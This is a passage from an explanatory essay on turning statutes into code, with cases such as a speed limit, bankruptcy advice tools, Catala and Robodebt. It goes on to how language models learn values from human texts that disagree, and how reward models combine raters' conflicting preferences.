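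Some of these differences may have come from bugs, but correct programs can differ almost as much. Suppose the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and a sensor records ten speeds, one second apart: 28, 31, 33, 30, 32, 37, 34, 29, 31, 30. Here are three programs that someone could defend.

| What counts as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 30 | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch of readings above 30 | 3 |
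| Each unbroken stretch above 30 that includes a reading above 35 | 1 |

The third program issues no tickets if its tolerance is ten miles per hour instead of five. The number of tickets the first program issues depends on the sensor as well as the driving, since taking two readings a second would roughly double the tickets for the same drive.

A speed limit doesn't specify how many offences a stretch of driving contains. This didn't matter when an officer with a speed gun took one reading and stopped the car, so even a rule about numbers has open texture when someone applies it with a new instrument. The rule also doesn't specify a tolerance. Ars Technica notes that most police officers ignore the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit, and some of the students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Some tolerance is also practical, because the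 test car exceeded the limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

A speed limit can still be written as code. If a legislature adopted any row of the table, counting tickets would have a single answer. Shay and her colleagues report that the specification reduced the differences between programs but didn't remove them. When the legislature hasn't decided, the programmers decide themselves, usually without noticing that they are making policy. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers therefore warned against handing this work to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision by someone with the authority to make rules. When asked afterwards, the programmers said they wouldn't want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

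Exceptions are harder to settle in advance than tolerances. A driver who speeds to get a badly injured passenger to hospital may have a defence of necessity, and Hartzog and colleagues point out that the designer of a fully automatic system must foresee all such cases before it runs. They recommend keeping a person later in the process, for instance to hear appeals. That seems right for speeding, because a driver can appeal after getting the ticket and suffers little harm in the meantime. It also means the code captures only part of the practice, and people must do the rest.

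Sometimes the people in charge change a rule so that a machine can apply it. In baseball, the official strike zone is a space above home plate whose height depends on the batter's stance. Major League Baseball's automated system instead uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's height. Even when the system makes no errors, it applies a different rule from the official one, whether or not fans prefer it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this kind of deliberate gap between a clear rule and its enforcement by technology.

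### Encoding the same statute more than once

The students at West Point had no legal training, so people who know the law might agree more. At a 2021 conference on AI and law, Alice Witt presented an experiment in which three people spent two weeks encoding the same short sections of a copyright law. They used a language made for legal rules, which can express obligations, permissions and exceptions. In the second week, they agreed on a list of terms before they started coding, and the similarity of their rules rose from 16% to 38%.

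*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post by someone who works on encoding law, points out that people who have agreed on their terms will write rules that look more alike, and the increase may reflect only that. With three participants, it could also easily be due to chance. The remaining differences are hard to interpret too, because one person may write "car in a park" as a single condition while another writes "is a car" and "is in a park" as two, even though both programs give the same answer in every case. So a figure of 38% doesn't mean that the three disagreed about 62% of the law.

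The blogger proposes a better test: decide on an interpretation first, tell the coders how the rules should behave, and then check whether each program behaves that way. This would separate coders who read a statute differently from coders who read it the same way but wrote different code.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Code-ifying the Law*, because they chose a statute in which one part had an accepted reading. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that would question debtors and advise them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and certain student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so someone who owes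 child support and a student loan should get an answer about both.

Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about the three kinds of debt. One came from a mixed team and the other from a pair of computer scientists, so adding a lawyer made no visible difference, though a study with so few teams could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Several teams of computer scientists thought the excerpt allowed someone who had committed fraud to escape repayment by taking out a student loan. One of them remarked that this didn't seem right but seemed to be what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support.

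The law students mostly understood the statute, but errors arose when they explained it to the programmers. Five of the six mixed teams used an outline or flowchart for this, which often left out what should happen when someone had several kinds of debt. The programmer then treated the outline as final. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the code worked, and the two kept going back to the statute together. Their final plan was a set of if-then branches that both could read.

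This result is striking because the failures were in the part of the law that Surden's thesis counts as suitable for code. The participants were students or recent graduates who finished within five hours, and a competent lawyer and a competent programmer with enough time would probably have got it right. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the result to well-funded commercial software. Still, the failures were ordinary coding errors in a task that people often expect to be easy. They were not caused by anything in the statute that rules can't express.

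The excerpt also contains a phrase that does call for judgement, "undue hardship". A court can cancel student loans if repaying them would cause undue hardship, and American courts use two tests to decide this. The more common and stricter test requires debtors to show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The other test lets judges consider all the circumstances.

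Six of the nine computer science teams kept the phrase "undue hardship" and let users decide whether it applied to them. Two imported a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers, and one left the exception out, so its tool told every debtor with a student loan that the loan would survive bankruptcy. Of the six mixed teams, one told users to see a lawyer, and five tried to make the courts' tests precise, which made them harsher. Many replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

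The poverty line is attractive because any program can check an income against it. The law students knew that the courts' test was wider, but they narrowed it because they believed a program needed sharp boundaries. This hurt debtors who might have won in court. None of the six would let a court use their tool to decide cases, while 15 of the 19 computer scientists would.

### Citizenship, tax and family benefits

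Other attempts have gone much better. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and their colleagues published "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program". They had translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The Act's first rule makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, one of the parents is a citizen or is settled there. In logical form it becomes roughly

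$$\text{citizen}(x) \leftarrow \text{born}(x,t) \wedge t \geq t_0 \wedge \text{parent}(y,x) \wedge \big(\text{citizen}(y,t) \vee \text{settled}(y,t)\big),$$

where born$(x,t)$ means that $x$ was born in the United Kingdom at time $t$, and $t_0$ is the date on which the Act came into force. To find out whether a child is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion and looks for facts that satisfy each condition. It can also print the chain of rules behind its answer, which makes it much easier to dispute than a bare yes or no.

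Some provisions of the Act are still awkward to program. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as meeting the conditions "unless the contrary is shown". The program therefore has to draw a conclusion from missing evidence, and someone has to make sure that the conclusion is withdrawn if the parents turn up. Prolog can draw the conclusion because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false. Other phrases cannot be handled this way. Adults who apply for naturalisation must be of good character, and a logic program has to leave that judgement to somebody else. Even the more technical-looking term "settled" depends on whether a person is ordinarily resident, and courts have had to work out what that means.

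Tax authorities have had to encode law for decades. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the French authority, which must calculate what every taxpayer owes from a tax code of about 3,500 pages. The authority relied on a language called M, which dates from 1990, and a system that had become fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers working with the authority reconstructed exactly what programs in M mean and wrote a new language, M++, and a compiler for both. One aim is to prove that the program computes what the law requires. The paper adds that M++ is meant to follow the tax code section by section, so that a reader of a clause can find its code.

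*Catala* (2021) introduced a language built on a similar idea. Statutes usually state a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many pages later. In an ordinary language, a programmer has to combine them into one long condition, which breaks when parliament amends a single exception. In Catala, the programmer writes each piece of code next to the passage it translates and marks it as a rule or an exception. When the researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the government's official implementation. This is good evidence for the method, since the bug had remained in a program that calculated real payments.

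Whether lawyers can check such code is less clear. In a small study, the researchers taught French lawyers some Catala in about two hours, then showed them a program for part of the US tax code that contained a deliberate error. Seven said they could certify that the program did exactly what the law says, but only two of them spotted the error, so five were prepared to certify a program that was wrong. The researchers call the results very encouraging, and perhaps they are, given that the lawyers had only two hours of training and were working with foreign law.

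The rules that worked have much in common. They were written for offices that handle millions of cases, and were meant to lead any two clerks to the same result. The facts arrive as dates, sums and family relationships, often on a form. Where a clause is unclear, an authority can choose a reading and apply it to everyone until a court objects. These features come from how people have organised tax and citizenship, so whether a rule can go into code depends partly on the institution around it. These areas still involve judgement, but it tends to move to the people who fill in the inputs or choose the readings. Surden observed at the 2013 conference that commercial US tax software involves many such design decisions, which the tax authority accepts more or less without question.

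### Robodebt

In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The program compared the income recipients had reported with annual income records from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the program typically spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

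But entitlement depended on what someone had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other 13. The program averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and bills her for some of her benefits. She can disprove the debt only by finding old payslips or bank statements.

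In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was not lawful. By then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Escher and colleagues cite assessments that attribute the scheme's design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money, and note that its developers did not use standards that lawyers and officials had proposed.

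The averaging was an error of law. The program did the division correctly, and testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Colorado's benefits system, by contrast, had a coding error. Its programmers had added a question asking applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a word that appeared in none of the relevant laws or guidance. A careful comparison of the code with the statute could have caught this. Better languages and tests help with coding errors, but somebody with the power to stop the project has to act on errors of law.

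Robodebt is evidence that automation can multiply a bad decision. The government lacked data on people's fortnightly income, so it guessed by averaging. A caseworker who averaged one person's income might have had to explain it to that person, but the program repeated the mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Robodebt is weak evidence for the argument, sometimes made, that welfare law is too subtle for machines, because the rule about fortnightly income is arithmetic and a program with the right data could have applied it correctly.

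### Language models as encoders

Language models can draft a program from a statute in seconds, which removes much of the labour that made these projects slow. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme had models translate tax problems into logic programs, which a separate solver then ran. The solver does the calculation instead of the model, and a person can inspect the program. The approach worked much better when the statute was already in logical form and the models could see similar cases translated the same way. This is encouraging for tax advice, but it doesn't show how far a model can be trusted to translate the statute itself.

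The older experiments suggest what to check when a model does that translation. A model told to write code for a speed limit has to choose a tolerance and a unit of offence, as the students did, and its output may not flag those choices. Running it many times would reveal some of them as differences between drafts, but a model that made the same choice every time would look reliable while still making policy that no legislature had approved. Comparing its code with a reference program would have the same weakness as the copyright study, because different code can behave the same way. It would be more useful to run every draft against cases that lawyers have written with agreed answers, including awkward ones such as the debtor who owes both child support and a student loan. Writing the cases takes legal work, but probably less than encoding the whole statute by hand.

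Every tool in Escher and colleagues' study took its input through buttons, checkboxes or menus, and no team considered letting debtors describe their situation in their own words. Putting a language model in front of the program would make this possible. The model might read that a debtor has given up her car but kept her dog, and record whether she has a minimal standard of living. The rest of the program would be easy to check, but the model's answer about her standard of living would decide the case.

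## What a model can learn from human texts that contradict one another

The courts' tests for undue hardship don't exactly define a minimal standard of living, so a model deciding whether a debtor has one must rely on what it learned from text. Judges, columnists and debtors have all written about this subject, and they disagree.

### Learning a standard that nobody wrote down

Suppose a character in a novel missed his mother's funeral and tells his sister, "I'm sorry you feel that way." She is more likely to walk out than to hug him. If he says "I should have been there", she is less likely to walk out. During pretraining, a model gets a smaller penalty when it predicts these reactions well. Over thousands of such scenes, it tends to learn a difference between the two sentences that the novelists knew but never spelled out. It can learn this without a definition of an apology, though it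 may also pick up features of the wording that only happen to accompany good apologies.

Queloz (2025) similarly argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that a model may learn to track consistency because doing so helps it predict words. The training objective doesn't include consistency, but a word that is consistent with the preceding text is more likely to come next. Nobody can tell from the objective alone how far a model has learned to do this.

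The objective itself is simple. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be how often people continue the context $c$ with $x$, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the probability the model gives to that continuation. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy*,

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\ln q(x \mid c),$$

and it is lowest when $q$ equals $p$.

For example, suppose 100 people complete the sentence "Telling a friend that you love her ugly present is", and seventy write "wrong" while thirty write "fine". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the best value is $q = 0.7$, with a penalty of about 0.61. A model that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 1.39, almost all of it from the thirty people who wrote "fine". The best value is still 0.7 even if the seventy are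 right about white lies.

Queloz reports that after "the best type of pet is a", GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave "dog" a probability of 59.49%, "cat" 18.74% and "horse" 0.72%. These probabilities are weak evidence of which pet is best.

A program still has to turn probabilities into an answer, which it can do in two obvious ways. It can sample, answering "wrong" 70% of the time. Two people who ask the same question will then get opposite verdicts with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%, which would be intolerable in deciding whether to send someone to prison. Or it can always give the most likely answer. It will then be consistent, but it will never give the minority view, and its output would be the same if the split were 51 to 49.

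*Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) describes some pluralists' worry that models trained on large bodies of text will adopt the majority's standards and erase the rest. In the example, pretraining doesn't erase the minority, since the best predictor keeps the minority's 30%. The minority is lost after pretraining, when the program always picks the most likely answer, or before it, because some people's views rarely get into print.

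A chatbot isn't limited to one word and can answer that people disagree. But it still has to choose what to say about the disagreement, and a debtor who asks whether she qualifies for relief needs to know more than that opinions vary.

### Whose voice the model predicts

The split of 70 to 30 leaves out who the writers were. Suppose 60 of the sentences come from sermons, and 57 of those condemn the lie, while 40 come from advice columns, and only 13 of those do. A model that can tell a sermon from an advice column should give "wrong" 95% in the first and about 33% in the second. Its average penalty then falls from 0.61 to about 0.37, so pretraining rewards a model for working out what kind of person is writing. In general, if $s$ stands for a kind of writer,

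$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\; p(x \mid s, c).$$

The best prediction is therefore a mixture of what different writers would say, weighted by how likely each writer is in the context. This describes the output of a perfect predictor, however it is produced, so the network need not contain a list of writers. The setting also affects the mixture, since far fewer writers would excuse a kind lie told under oath.

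So a pretrained model can produce different opinions of white lies. A developer can make one opinion much more likely by fine-tuning, but a user can also change how likely each one is, perhaps by accident. For example, asking "Wouldn't it be cruel to tell her?" can make the model more likely to answer "yes", because people often answer that kind of question with "yes".

Naming a culture does not seem to work like naming a type of publication, though in principle it should. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with data on real people's values along six dimensions. On nearly every dimension, the models' profiles of all the countries clustered near the middle, and overall they differed markedly from the human data. Closeness to the human data is therefore a poor measure on its own, because a model that always answers near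 the middle will look well informed about any country whose people's values really are near the middle. Using a language that matched the culture usually helped.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries. With a simple instruction, a model's answers were on average 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. Another country's answers were therefore a better guide to what Japanese people think than the answers of a model told to respond as a Japanese person.

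This comparison may be a little harsh. The human figures are probably national averages, which vary less than individual answers, and Khan and colleagues ran the models at a setting that favours the most likely answer, which hides any spread. When they tried prompts that a program had tuned on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. This still fails their standard, but the size of the improvement suggests that the simple instruction had not brought out everything the models had learned.

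### The web of truth

People contradict one another about facts too, and a lot of what they write is false. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason why models might still learn what is true from such texts. He thinks there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", in which true things are connected and lies don't fit.

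Queloz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, asks what truth would have to be like for this to work. Truths would have to be *consistent*, meaning they don't contradict one another. This is a weak condition, since even unrelated truths can meet it. They would also have to be *coherent*, meaning some give reasons to accept others. For example, anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York. Queloz calls truth in a domain *systematic* if it is both consistent and coherent.

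He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, at the left end of the middle row. Seven things are true of it:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the square where the third column meets the middle row.

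Someone who had never read the fifth truth could still work it out from the others. The second and third put the x in the middle row, and the seventh rules out that row's square in the third column, so the x can't be in the third column. But if the seventh truth were missing too, they couldn't work this out, because the x could be at either end of the row.

Queloz calls this benefit self-completion. Systematic truth also allows self-correction. If several witnesses collude to deceive a detective, their story will probably contradict something the detective has established, which gives the detective reason to doubt the rest of it. A model could in principle discount bad sources in its training data in the same way, and use the most reliable sources to decide between two stories that are equally coherent.

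The same connections can spread an error. Someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague and that Keats died in Rome can infer that either Paris is west of Prague or Keats did not die in Rome. If she later comes to believe that Paris is east of Prague but keeps the inferred statement, she has to conclude that Keats did not die in Rome. A careful reasoner would drop the inferred statement, because her only reason to believe it was that Paris is west of Prague. But a model that learns from text may not keep track of which of its beliefs depend on which others.

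Queloz thinks that current models use all this only in limited and indirect ways. His main question is whether even much better training could enable them to use it in every subject.

### When values conflict

He thinks that they could not in ethics and politics if value pluralism is true. He takes pluralism to consist of four claims.

1. There are several basic values, and none of them reduces to the others.
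2. Some of them conflict, even for one person with plenty of time and money. Examples are truthfulness and kindness, and justice and mercy.
3. Many of them are incommensurable. No common unit measures a gain in one against a loss in another, and no general rule says which comes first.
4. Truths about what is valuable need not fit together into a single system.

In an earlier draft, Queloz contrasts these claims with the four opposite claims of value monism. The best-known monists are utilitarians, who hold that only utility, such as the satisfaction of preferences, is valuable in itself. Every apparent conflict can then be settled by calculating utility, and the truths about value form a system after all. Pluralists think values have no common measure, but they don't conclude that choices between them are arbitrary. People can have good reasons to put kindness first, but those reasons depend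 on the occasion.

The important difference for a model is what it can infer from a conflict. If one guidebook says that a museum opens at nine and another says ten, at least one of them is wrong about today, and a visitor should be less confident of both until she finds out which. But if she believes that she ought to tell a friend the truth about his poems and also that she ought to spare his feelings, her inability to do both gives her no reason to think that either belief is mistaken. She has to judge which matters more here, and she still holds the other belief afterwards. She may regret hurting her friend, and may even owe him an apology for something she was right to do.

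Queloz concludes that it will be harder for models to go beyond their training data about values. When two writers disagree about a white lie, a model can't infer that one of them is an unreliable source. It also can't work out a missing verdict about loyalty and honesty from verdicts about kindness and honesty. Queloz thinks making the data consistent would only do harm, and he criticises a project that extracted norms from a language model and then filtered them for consistency, because this removes part of what the model was supposed to learn.

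Such beliefs may not contradict one another. "Honesty counts against the lie" and "kindness counts in favour of it" are consistent, as are W. D. Ross's moral principles. Queloz's argument about models requires only that someone could know every relevant consideration and still be unable to deduce which should prevail. It doesn't depend on the claim, made by some pluralists, that in a real dilemma a person ought, all things considered, to do each of two incompatible things. The argument therefore rests mainly on a lack of coherence, and would hold even if there were no contradictions.

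Some researchers have tried to represent conflicts instead of averaging them. The model Kaleido learned from 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations. Given "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", it generates a hundred considerations, such as honesty and the friend's well-being. It then drops the irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores the rest on relevance and on whether they support telling the lie. This is a better answer than "wrong" with 70% confidence, and it may remind people of considerations they had missed. But another model, GPT-4, generated the training examples, so a high relevance score means roughly that GPT-4 would probably have mentioned that value. The score doesn't measure how much the value should count.

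Queloz also argues that nobody else can make this last judgement for the person who has to act. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can get a complete list of considerations from a model, but she still has to decide which matter most to her, and she partly finds out who she is by deciding. This argument is convincing for careers but less so for sentencing or marking essays, where people hope the outcome won't depend on which judge or teacher they get. For these practices, the first problem, that the texts don't determine how to weigh one value against another, is more serious.

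### How orderly values are, compared with facts

Some object that values are more systematic than pluralists think. Joshua Greene, a psychologist with utilitarian sympathies, thinks that people should make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines. Pluralists reply that moral traditions with very different origins have accumulated over centuries, and that anyone who thinks they form a neat system should explain how they came to form one.

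People who aren't utilitarians can also find some order in morality. A man who thinks it wrong to beat a dog because it feels pain has a reason to think it wrong to beat a pig. Lawyers extend rulings to similar cases in much the same way, and campaigners have often changed people's minds by pointing out that they treat like cases differently. So reasoning can fill some gaps in a moral outlook, and some errors show up as inconsistencies. Queloz can accept this, because he claims only that truths about values are "at least partly asystematic". But then his argument doesn't establish how much harder values are for a model to learn than facts, and the difference could be small in much of everyday morality.

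Another objection is that science is patchy too. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright holds that scientific theories form a patchwork of models that each work in a limited area, with no overarching system. Queloz answers that there is a good deal of order within each area, and that all the models describe the same material world, whereas moral theories have nothing comparable to describe. The second point is stronger, because we can test even a coherent scientific theory against the world and find it wrong. The first is weaker, because if local order is enough for a language model to fill gaps in chemistry, it should also help with promises or contract law.

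Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, blame the models instead of the subject matter. They argue that neural networks are "structurally indifferent to systematicity", meaning that nothing in a network's design guarantees that if it can represent "John loves Mary", it can also represent "Mary loves John". Queloz uses the term slightly differently. They compare techniques such as training on human feedback to the extra assumptions that astronomers once added to save the Earth-centred model of the heavens. They also cite models that solved competition mathematics problems but failed when they had to chain two primary-school problems together.

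If Eponon and colleagues are right, models should have trouble with new combinations in geography as well as in ethics. They cite the persistent difficulty of the puzzles in a test called ARC, but scores on its first version have risen sharply with newer models. High scores don't refute the claim that the models' design fails to guarantee systematicity, but they make the missing guarantee look less important. Eponon and colleagues themselves call it an empirical bet that society will need AI with this kind of systematicity. Their diagnosis is compatible with Queloz's, because even a perfect reasoner could not deduce how to weigh honesty against kindness if nothing in ethics settles it.

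### Arguments as well as verdicts

The example of the 100 sentences also treats each text as a bare verdict, which real texts rarely are. A columnist who excuses a white lie usually says why, and readers write in to object. A model that predicts these exchanges has to learn more than the 70 to 30 split, because it also has to learn which considerations people bring up and which replies they find hard to answer.

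This is the main concern of andreiski, the blogger who argues that some defences of free will are better than others even if nobody can settle whether free will exists. The post describes an influential proposal, which andreiski helped write, for making models pluralistic. Under it, a model could list all the reasonable answers, let users steer it to one of them, or reproduce the proportions in which people hold them. All three options leave out the reasons for the answers. andreiski imagines a therapist who thinks for a long time about whether a client should leave her partner, and then tells her that she could leave or stay.

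Some arguments can be better than others even if the disagreements never end. The post takes an explanation from the philosopher David Chalmers, who says that every philosophical argument has premises that a reasonable person can deny, and that denying one is a way to avoid the conclusion. People then argue about the premise, and can again give reasons. This explains how a practice can have standards without reaching agreement. It is also compatible with pluralism, since one of the premises may be about which value matters more.

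The post then distinguishes two things a model might do. *Working within norms* means producing something that meets an existing standard, such as a proof in a formal system or a sonnet that scans. *Working on norms* means helping people see what standard they are using, compare it with others and perhaps change it. A writing assistant that only makes prose "better" works within a norm its user may never have noticed. A more useful one might ask whether an essay is meant to persuade or to explore, and explain the drawbacks of each choice. The blogger attributes chatbots' flattery to a confusion of the two, because the model takes the user's existing commitments as the standard when the user wanted advice about them.

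Prediction gives a model plenty of material for both, since people often argue in writing about standards. But prediction rewards the model as much for predicting a persuasive bad argument as for predicting a good one. To prefer the good one reliably, a model needs further training, and the people who design that training have to judge which arguments are good.

### Whether models have coherent values

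Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' preferences are much more orderly than one might expect if a model is a mixture of voices. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose A or B and write nothing else. The researchers asked about pairs repeatedly and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

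They then checked whether a single scale could explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve. Let $d$ be the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time, and as the gap grows it should choose the outcome with the higher mean more often. This scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, had a probability below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would give cycles in a quarter of cases, since two of the eight possible patterns for three pairs are cycles. On open questions,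 such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

The rankings of larger models also resembled one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this. If so, people who consult several chatbots for a range of views would get less variety than they expect.

They also compared how much models value human lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, for the utility of $N$ lives, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American ones. They note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

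Khan and colleagues suspected that the answers depended on how the question was asked. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forces a choice, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

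Both results can be right. A person who believes that all lives count equally might still lean one way if forced to choose, and that lean would be some evidence about her. But an exchange rate of ten to one suggests that the model would give up ten Americans to save one Japanese person, and a model that declines to rank them whenever it can has not shown that it would make that trade. Which result matters more depends on how the model is used. In conversation, it can nearly always give a neutral answer, but it may not be able to in a program that has to put one of two patients first on a list.

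Khan and colleagues also varied how they presented ordinary survey questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the number of an option instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results for several cultural dimensions, and so did casting the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. People's answers also shift with the wording of a survey, and a coach and a manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, but the effect of reversing the options is harder to justify.

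These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because the two papers tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues mostly tested whether choices fit together within one format, with the order of options averaged out, while Khan and colleagues tested whether choices stay the same across formats. A model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle, then produce a different ranking, also without cycles, when the format changes. Khan and colleagues say that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances and that their work doesn't invalidate such tests. Both papers date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

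Neither experiment is evidence against pluralism. A forced choice between A and B can't record that two options are incommensurable, and the method then places every outcome on one scale, though pluralists say values share no such scale. A judge who has to decide every case also leaves a record that someone could turn into a ranking, even if she never had a common measure for the values she was weighing. If pluralists are right, a model's very tidy ranking may be more orderly than the practice it learned from. According to Eponon and colleagues, Queloz took up a related problem, which they call "spurious systematicity", in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, part of an exchange that followed Leuenberger (2025). The concern is that corrective training makes a model's answers about values look systematic and so hides the underlying conflicts.

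## Turning disagreeing judgements into one reward

A model trained only to predict text can assign 30% probability to a view that 30% of writers hold. The usual next stage is to train it on people's comparisons of its answers. That stage requires one number for each answer, so it has to combine disagreeing judgements into a single ranking.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to say to a friend who has given her an ugly present. The chatbot writes two answers, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of questions.

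The developer then fits a reward model to their choices, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap is about 2.2 if 90% pick A, and zero if raters split evenly.

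Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases the score alone tends to find strange texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The training program looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

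where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$.

This weight strongly affects how often the model gives the answer that a minority of raters prefer. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives them equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers A about 98% of the time.

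### What one score loses

Now suppose there are three possible answers about the gift. A is to tell the friend plainly that it is ugly, B is to thank her for the thought without mentioning its looks, and C is to say "I love it." Honesty matters most to 55% of raters, who rank the answers A-B-C. The other 45% care most about the friend's feelings and rank them B-C-A.

A majority puts A first, and A would beat each of the others 55 to 45 in a two-way vote. But if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model ranks B first. Everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 55% and C 22.5%. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

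Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The fitted scores then rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here orders answers by the average share of comparisons they win. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as which value a rater puts first.

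B may be a reasonable winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last, and many people would defend a rule that picks the tactful answer. But the developer probably didn't know that this was the rule, and the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. A would win if C weren't in the data, or if raters mostly compared A with B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of answers and changes as the data come in. The winning answer may therefore depend on what else the model happened to write.

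Raters can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55% claimed to rank the answers A-C-B, A would win 55% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 45%. By pretending to prefer a lie to tactful silence, they would get the plain truth they wanted. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users have more when a company trains on their ratings.

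A second case is harder for any voting rule. Three equally large groups judge three drafts of an apology. Draft A explains the mistake, B acknowledges the hurt, and C offers compensation. The groups rank them A-B-C, B-C-A, and C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters therefore prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

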